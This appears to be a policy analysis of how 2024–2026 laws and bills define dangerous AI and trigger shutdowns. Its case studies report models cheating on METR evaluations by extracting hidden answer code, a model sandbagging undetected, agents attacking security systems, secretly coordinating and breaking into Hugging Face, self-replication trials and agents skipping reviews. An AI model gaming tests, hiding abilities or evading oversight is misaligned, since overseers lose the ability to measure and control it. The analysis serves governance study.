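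Both kinds of error grow with time. Chips get cheaper, so more companies cross a fixed line with unremarkable models. Training methods also improve, so a developer needs fewer operations to reach a given capability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number needed for language models had been halving about every eight months. If that pace continued after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, then by December 2026 a developer could match a model that had taken 10^25 operations in August 2024 with about 9 × 10^23, which is just below even MIRI's limit. For this reason, the draft treaty would restrict research into more efficient methods. Other proposals provide for revising the line, in one case at least once a year. Heim and Koessler, who study computing thresholds, recommend revising it as often as every couple of months.

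### A model just under the line

Suppose that a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens. The total is 9.3 × 10^24 operations, 7% below the EU line. The company then improves the model in four steps:

1. It spends 5 × 10^23 operations on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems in mathematics and programming. The EU counts this as training, so the total rises to 9.8 × 10^24.
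2. It lets the model work on each problem for an hour instead of a minute. This takes a lot of computation, but none of it is training.
3. It gives the model a web browser, a command line and a file for its notes.
4. It runs fifty copies at once, which divide up the work and check each other's results.

After the fourth step, the model may be able to break into computers that it could not have broken into after the first. The official total has not changed since the first step and is still 2% below the threshold. California's law also counts reinforcement learning but not the other three steps, so the same example scaled up to that law's 10^26 threshold would give the same result.

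Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques of this kind in 2023 and found that most improved test results as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. Some matched more than a twentyfold increase. A technique equivalent to a fivefold increase would make the company's model perform like one trained with about 4.7 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU line.

The AI Act lets the Commission override the line and designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, test results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach in the EU market. The Commission could therefore take the browser and the command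 line into account, but it would first have to learn about them, and the annex gives no weights for the criteria. Some criteria also have little to do with danger. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use it, and a good translation model might easily reach that number.

SB 53 has no such override. A California state department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them.

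### From Seoul to the EU's systemic risks

If computing power is only a filter, somebody still has to decide which capabilities are dangerous. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds too, and aimed to have proposals ready before a summit in Paris in February 2025.

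By the Paris summit, about a dozen companies had published their thresholds, but the governments had not agreed on any. The companies' terms don't match. Google DeepMind uses "critical capability level" for any of its thresholds, while OpenAI reserves "Critical" for the higher of its two levels.

Later laws made such documents compulsory without settling what they should contain. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities and what they will do when a model passes a threshold, but lets them set the thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes a little further. According to Zhang and colleagues, it names four risks that need special attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.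 Developers must define tiers of risk by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. A company that wants to avoid a delay can still set a tier slightly above the capabilities it expects its next model to have.

The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This threshold rises whenever a company releases a more advanced model. If a small model with published weights can help a novice make a dangerous virus, it may meet the definition when it is released but no longer meet it two years later, although the virus is just as dangerous. Conversely, if every model were harmless, the most advanced would still have high-impact capabilities under this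 definition.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information from developers, and has done so with more than 30 AI companies, according to the trade publication Forkast. It can then evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the EU, the Commission can request that the developer reduce that risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses. The Act applies the "serious and substantiated concern" condition only to the milder request, to reduce the risk. For a recall, the Commission need only consider it "necessary and appropriate", a standard about as undefined as "threat to the peace".

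### Red lines

Some scientists want governments to forbid certain capabilities outright. In March 2024 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

1. be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
2. take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
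3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
4. be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The proposal did not say who would certify that a system had crossed a line. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two systems had already crossed the line on self-replication. They gave ordinary models from Meta and Alibaba, each with about 70 billion parameters, access to a computer and told them to replicate themselves. Meta's model started a working copy of itself in 50% of the trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%.

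The researchers considered this an early warning, and it may have been one. But the models were copying files on a machine whose owners had asked them to, and neither could have kept a copy running for long if people had tried to delete it. If the red line had triggered an emergency shutdown, officials would have had to take two widely used and fairly harmless models offline, along with almost any later model that can use a command line. A better red line would specify conditions, such as the system being able to copy itself onto computers it has no permission to use and stay there while people look for it, though this is harder to test safely.

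A Chinese framework of July 2025, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the company Concordia AI, adds "yellow lines" as early warnings before the red ones. According to Zhang and colleagues, approaching a yellow line calls for more protection and oversight, while crossing a red one can stop further development or release. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to getting and spreading harmful biological agents, which the framework links to particular tests. Nearly any biology textbook lowers those barriers slightly, so the tests would largely determine which systems count as dangerous.

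In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed a call for governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The call gave examples but left governments to choose the lines. With less than a month to go, no agreement appears close.

### OpenAI's "Critical" model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the first time the highest level in a company's framework had come into play for one of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

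1. With nobody guiding it, it can discover and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many well-protected systems that matter in the real world. A zero-day exploit is a method of attack that uses a flaw unknown to the software's makers.
2. It can devise and carry out new strategies for cyberattacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

Without waiting for a firm finding, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and used software to monitor the model's reasoning for risky behaviour.

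It made the finding on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The developers worried that some answers had been in the training data, so they built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser and take full control of a well-protected operating system.

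This is impressive evidence of skill, but it does not clearly show that the threshold as written was met. The examples concern one browser and one operating system, while the first condition requires "many" hardened systems and exploits of all severity levels. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, but its experts still had to judge how many systems count as "many", and the company was judging its own product.

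OpenAI concluded that its new safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the Critical finding. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions. For everyone else, the model refuses more requests, and a monitoring system can stop its work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks that summer, but because of the intrusion at Hugging Face rather than the finding.

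Releasing a Critical model is defensible if the safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a single success could be catastrophic, the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse is the more important figure.

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that a capability threshold can also miss models that cause harm. Astra took no part in it, and OpenAI had not placed any earlier model at the Critical level, so the agents that broke into another company's computers were running on models below the threshold. OpenAI later built a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. A trigger based on capability alone would have covered Astra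 but not Sol, which was more inclined to misbehave.

If a statute had allowed the government to halt any model its developer placed at the Critical level, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to decide that one browser and one operating system are not "many". It could be fairly open about Astra partly because the finding had few consequences beyond those the company chose. A government that wants to rely on such findings needs its own testers, or at least the right to repeat the company's tests.

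### Superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means an AI system far more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill of March 2026 from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quotes this demand in its findings.

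That threshold is so high that an AI able to design a pandemic and hide from its operators might not meet it if it wrote worse novels than the best novelists and argued worse than the best barristers. The wording suits a public appeal, but its signatories would hardly want a regulator to ignore such a system.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar attempted a legal definition in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and changed it within three weeks. Their summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that shows, or could easily be modified to show, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". When they introduced the bill on 23 September, the press release referred to AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" (reprinted in Orlando Advocate's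 *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*).

The change matters because "match" and "a broad range" would probably have covered systems already on sale. For some years, chatbots have matched ordinary people at translation, programming, summarising documents and passing professional exams. The later wording is narrower, but it still doesn't specify which domains count or which humans to compare. GPT-6 Astra may exceed an average adult at most desk tasks and fall short of the best specialist at many of them. A developer could face up to twenty years in prison, and its lawyers would ask whether the law gave fair notice.

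The bill also has an alternative test, which Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes as covering a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This test avoids the comparison with humans, but nobody can test for that ability directly. Officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking and deception, and from what the system is connected to, since the same model might be able to carry out a plan from a large data centre but not from an isolated machine.

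The bill forbids developing superintelligence as well as deploying it, but neither test helps before the system exists. For the development stage, the bill relies on proxies. Stan reports that the bill's pause on advanced AI would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions.

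Officials could test for the precursors much sooner than for superintelligence, which is an improvement. But the precursor on deception appears too broad. In 2022 Meta built Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, and researchers later documented how it deceived human opponents by making alliances it then betrayed. Cicero would apparently meet the precursor, though it could do little besides play Diplomacy. A narrower precursor might cover only deception of the people who test or supervise the system.

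Other proposals have similar problems. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 operations and includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance in its definition of superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, proposes a licensing system in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. Developers would need a licence to train models above 10^25 operations, and AI systems "must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks", however much computation they use. A new safety board would define the detailed thresholds and could order shutdowns. The proposal would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which, read literally, would ban a coding assistant that corrects a mistake in training software.

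ControlAI also helped a British MP, Alex Sobel, draft an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes its definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The definition focuses on what would alarm a government and doesn't mention general intelligence, so it could cover a system that was brilliant at hacking and poor at everything else. However, the word "and" means that a system must be capable of all three, so the definition would exclude one that could escape its operators and hide for years but could not upset relations between states.

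The word "superintelligence" is becoming less useful in American law. President Trump has told his administration to use his preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", in government documents, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An agency following that instruction could use the same term for a spam filter and a system that Congress wanted to ban.

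### Eleven hours or 270

Suppose drafters avoid all these words and choose a number from a test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures, the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks, records how often it succeeds at each, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, from a few minutes to a day or so. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of eight hours can do about half of the tasks that take a person a working day, though it may finish them in minutes.

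In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out how the hidden tests would mark its work. METR (2026) reported what happened to the estimate under different ways of scoring these attempts. Imagine that a law had set an emergency trigger at 40 hours, about one working week:

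| How METR counts cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Trigger at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not met |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Met |

The standard scoring method makes sense if the purpose is to learn whether a model can do a week's work without cheating. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. But an official worried about loss of control might regard the cheating as the most alarming result, since extracting hidden code takes skill and a willingness to ignore instructions. Under the standard method, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so cheating would have helped GPT-5.6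 Sol stay below the trigger.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from OpenAI's other test results and the general trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This is a reasonable way for experts to reach a judgement, but an official could not use it if her statute allowed her to consider only the time horizon.

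METR believes that instructions and prompts influence how often a model cheats, so a clearer warning against cheating might also have changed the estimate without any change to the model.

### 62.7% or 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games without instructions. A player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then win, preferably in few moves. ARC Prize, the non-profit that publishes the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that humans could solve all of them.

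To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes the state of the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every company's model the same conditions and leaves the model to decide which notes to keep during the game. The second uses features that OpenAI designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second.

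If a trigger had been set at 90%, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra met it. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting with OpenAI's features, even when ARC Prize turned off its extended reasoning, but it never came near 90% with the standard harness. A trigger at 50% would have depended on reasoning effort as well, because Astra passed 50% in the standard harness only at the three highest levels.

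Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage made this mistake. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol. OpenAI had already found in July that changing two settings tripled Sol's scores.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but an emergency trigger should probably use the stronger one, because an attacker will use whatever software gets the most out of a model. But somebody may invent a better harness six months after a model's launch, and a model that was legally safe would then count as dangerous with no change to its parameters. Officials would have to keep testing old models, including published ones that nobody can withdraw.

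A high score would also be weak evidence of danger, so a shutdown triggered by ARC-AGI-3 would have stopped a model for solving puzzles well. ARC Prize notes that its games have a narrow scope and fixed rules and do not represent the complexity of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Tests aimed directly at a danger can understate it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), when OpenAI told Astra to underperform deliberately in evaluations, the model did so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra follows safety restrictions better than its predecessor, and nothing indicates that it hid its abilities without being told to. But a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can score low on purpose.

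The researcher Luca Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, then designing tests that could provide it. His example, which Scholefield and colleagues describe, is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A convincing result would be far stronger evidence than a score on a set of games. But such a trial could take months, and researchers would have to find a harmless substitute for the weapon.

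A statute could also settle in advance who bears the burden of proof when tests disagree. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety" instead of waiting for regulators to prove danger. Under that rule, the spread from 11 to over 270 hours would have counted against GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI would have had to produce better evidence before continuing. If the government had been required to prove that the model exceeded 40 hours, it would have failed, because METR endorsed none of the figures.

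## Defining danger by what has happened

Some legislators have defined dangerous AI by the harm a system does, or by conduct its developer did not intend, because a death toll is harder to dispute than a time horizon that might be 11 hours or 270 hours. Under these definitions, officials have to establish what happened instead of predicting what could happen.

### Deaths and dollars

California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

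1. It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 referred to "critical harm" and required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. In early 2026 they amended it to use the same term and numbers as California's law. They halved the casualty threshold to match, which suggests that the figure never depended much on evidence about AI.

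Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law lets officials shut down a model. Their definitions determine which risks developers must assess and publish plans for, and affect what developers must report. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's law allows 72 hours. A single injury counts as an incident if it results from a loss of control. Deception by a model to get round its developer's monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, when it shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

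North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and an attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer cost it about £300 million in profit, according to Miller's *Cyber security*. If an AI model had carried out both attacks without oversight, only the first would have met the $1 billion threshold in California's definition. The words "single incident" also exclude harm that builds up over time. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week, each in a different family, would never reach 50 deaths in one incident.

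### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the US government order the shutdown of AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

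The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
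4. A "loss-of-control scenario".

An occurrence counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming here means attacking a system to find its flaws, in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions.

Only the second kind of incident requires harm. The first can occur without the AI misbehaving, for example if an employee blocks a shutdown instruction.

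The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. For example, the system might disobey instructions in a context relating to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context". It might also change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorised access to its own weights. The bill introduces these examples with "including", so other unintended goals count too.

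That makes the definition very wide. Miller's company, HelmGuard, started monitoring its own AI agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and adding unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secrets from live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Miller says none of this was malicious. The secretary could still call each of these episodes a loss of control if the agents ran on a large enough model. Many other companies presumably have agents that behave the same way.

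An order would work as follows:

1. The secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This can range from suspending one user's account to shutting the system down.
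3. The company preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has complied. Officials check this by an audit, an inspection or similar means.
4. The secretary reports the determination and the order to Congress.
5. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
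6. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington.

A company that disobeys could pay up to $20 million a day. Because the trigger is so wide, the proportionality requirement would be the main restraint on officials. The secretary could lawfully find that a loss of control had occurred at HelmGuard's supplier, but could hardly justify shutting down a model with millions of users because of it.

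The text sets no end date for an order and does not require the secretary to lift it once the danger has passed. It also gives the company no right to petition again after the first 48 hours, so a company that repaired its model in the third month would depend on the secretary choosing to lift the order. Congress must receive the determination, but the secretary does not have to give the company reasons.

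Some supporters describe a broader power than the text provides. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill mentions a credible risk only when describing the controls that companies might have to build. The secretary could issue an order only after an incident had occurred. If a model could help a novice make a virus but nobody had yet used it to do so, the secretary would have no power over it, unless it had hidden the ability or done something else on the list.

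Each year, the secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems. This would let the law keep up with falling costs, much as researchers recommend for computing thresholds. The secretary could not redefine "covered incident", which sensibly prevents the official who uses the power from changing what triggers it. But where that definition is vague, the secretary would still decide what it means when applying it.

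### "Another high-stakes context"

"Another high-stakes context" is a residual clause, which judges usually interpret by asking what the items before it have in common. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court heard the appeal of a man convicted of arranging for a stolen aeroplane to cross state lines. The law on stolen vehicles listed cars, trucks, wagons and motorcycles, then "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Although an aeroplane fits those words, the court overturned the conviction because, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, the list called to mind things that travel on land.

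Interpreting a residual clause by what the items before it have in common requires a list, and the Kill Switch Act names only one item, critical infrastructure. A judge could decide that the relevant feature is that lives depend on it, that the economy depends on it, or that its failure would be expensive. A stock exchange, an election and a custody hearing are all high-stakes in some sense, and the bill gives no basis for including one and excluding another.

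Listing more examples does not always make a definition clearer. The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, or conduct presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Between 2007 and 2011 the Supreme Court tried four times to explain which other crimes the last phrase covered. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) it struck the phrase down as too vague. Justice Antonin Scalia noted that the listed crimes added to the confusion, because it was far from clear how much risk each posed. Even if courts tolerated more vagueness in a law on businesses, they would have the same trouble working out what the Kill Switch Act covers.

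### Britain's last-resort powers

In *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel (2026) set out an amendment that ControlAI had helped him draft, new clause 12 (NC12) of Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Eleven other MPs from several parties backed NC12, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

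NC12 would have allowed regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that they "used or deployed", in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need "reasonable grounds to believe" three things:

1. There is a security or operational compromise of one or more relevant computer systems.
2. The use or operation of an AI system that a data centre used or deployed has caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether or not the AI acted autonomously.
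3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. It must have a reasonable likelihood of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure or essential services, a significant loss of national security, defence or intelligence capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger requires that something has already gone wrong with a computer system, but the catastrophe need not have happened yet, so a minister would not have to wait for ten deaths. The clause contains no numbers, so the minister decides what counts as "large-scale", "significant" or "severe". But it does require "reasonable grounds to believe", which a court can examine. The American bill requires only that the secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, and sets no standard of proof.

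Within seven days of giving a direction, the minister would have to send Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would get a vote on ending the shutdown. Like the American bill, NC12 sets no end date, but a data centre's operator would know at least some of the conditions for reopening, because the regulations would require it to report the incident and take steps to prevent a recurrence before it could reopen. If the government closed premises or switched off equipment to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the action or award compensation.

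The clause would do less than ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, claimed in a post that Computer Weekly quotes. He argued that the clause would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. But an AI still in development has not compromised anything, and the clause defines "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. Superintelligence appears only in a list of topics for a report due every six months.

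### The Lords and the government's clause

The Commons finished with the bill on 16 June without adding NC12. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected one on digital sovereignty by 255 to 77. Peers then tried again in the House of Lords.

Baroness Kidron's proposed red lines, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), forbid six groups of capabilities, including self-replication, attacks on critical infrastructure and help for terrorists. A seventh item covers "other capabilities which are found to compromise" data or services. An AI product that counted as a digital service under the bill could go on sale only after the AI Security Institute confirmed that it had none of these capabilities. The seventh item depends on what a product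 can do, not how people use it, so it could block the sale of tools that security staff use to find flaws in their own networks.

A worse problem is that the first red line, read literally, would outlaw software that defends a hospital against hackers. Existing law defines the security of a computer system partly as its ability to resist actions that compromise data. Kidron's clause borrows that wording but forbids AI products from "resisting any action" that compromises data. A court would surely not read the clause literally, but a developer seeking approval would still want it rewritten.

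In early September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the shutdown power "a necessary emergency kill switch" because the government lacked a clear power to order an emergency shutdown. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the objection that British firms would still depend too much on foreign technology.

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). This is true but doesn't answer the proposal, which concerned particular systems and data centres in an emergency. Powers over those could still be useful in the UK even if they had no effect abroad.

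TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at a data company, makes a better objection. Large organisations run thousands of connected models and services, so stopping them all to deal with one agent could do more damage than the agent. The author would prefer companies to know which passwords and networks each agent can reach, and to be able to cut off one system at a time. But this is an argument for precise measures, and the American bill already includes suspending a single account.

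The government had also resisted singling out AI. In February a minister told MPs that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that naming AI would place "an undue priority on one category or source of risk", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. By the autumn the government's position had changed. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and promised to consider how the bill could better protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

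A week later the government tabled a clause of its own. It would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with further regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Miller reports that the clause is triggered by an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. It would let the government gather information, but nothing in the published accounts suggests it includes a shutdown power.

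Critics disagreed about whether this was too much or too little. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and penalise those that refused. The developer of a foreign model could come within the law as a critical supplier if a British energy company used the model. Smith also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving about a day for scrutiny. She feared that developers would delay launches in Britain, where, according to research she cited from the Centre for the Governance of AI, they already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases compared with the United States.

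Miller thought the clause too narrow. He pointed out that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and that the agent that tried to get HelmGuard's secrets caused no incident, so HelmGuard would have had no duty to report it. He and Smith may both be right, since when the power applies is a separate question from whom it covers, and each was addressing only one of them.

MPs debated the clause in late November. Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would capture, and he said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. If the minister responsible could not think of an example, companies can hardly be expected to know which incidents will bring inspectors. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the bill "upcoming" at the start of December, and the bill does not appear to have become law since.

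### The Hugging Face intrusion

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they managed to communicate through a message board. They exchanged around 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lieu's office identifies the model as GPT-5.6 Sol.

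Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked, and less at stealing the answers.

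Lieu's office presented the Kill Switch Act as a response to this incident. But the bill text on his website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so its drafters probably did not have the incident in mind. The bill's exclusion for testing is the clearest sign of this.

OpenAI could argue that the intrusion happened within structured testing, since the agents were taking a test the company had set and trying to find out how they would be scored. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, so "other structured testing" seems to leave room for tests in an uncontrolled one. The government could reply that the exclusion exists so that developers can provoke bad behaviour safely, and that Hugging Face never agreed to take part in a test. The government has the better argument, because otherwise a developer could escape the law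 by calling almost anything a test. But the wording gives a company facing a shutdown a respectable case.

A similar question arose that year with Anthropic's models. According to TechRadar, the company told the models they were in a simulation, but the test environment had been left connected to the internet by mistake, and they reached real systems. They therefore did so without breaking out of a controlled environment.

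SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, under which deceiving a developer does not count if it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion would not cover secret messages between agents. A drafter who borrowed this wording would still have to decide whether it covers hacking the wrong target during a hacking test.

If the government won the argument about testing, loss of control would be the best fit, because the agents broke through the restrictions on them. OpenAI could say that they were still pursuing the goal it had given them, a good score, and had only used forbidden means. But the bill's examples of loss of control include changing safety restrictions without permission, so its drafters were evidently concerned with means as well as ends. The other categories fit less well. No published account describes the agents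 resisting a shutdown instruction. Nobody died, and there appears to be no estimate of damage close to $100 million. The message board might count as concealment, but agents can go unnoticed without hiding anything.

The secretary could therefore probably have issued an order, but only after somebody had traced the attack to OpenAI. By 20 July the attack had been over for a week, and the bill would then have given OpenAI another 15 days, until 4 August, to report the incident.

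NC12 would have been harder to use, partly because it does not specify whether the "AI system" is the model or the copies of it that carried out the attack. If people in Britain were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model met the definition of "used or deployed". The attacking agents did not, because they were copies in an internal test that no customer could reach. If the "AI system" is the copies, NC12 exempts systems that are still being tested, which are often the ones their developer understands least. A British minister also could not have shut down the data centre if the agents ran in an American one.

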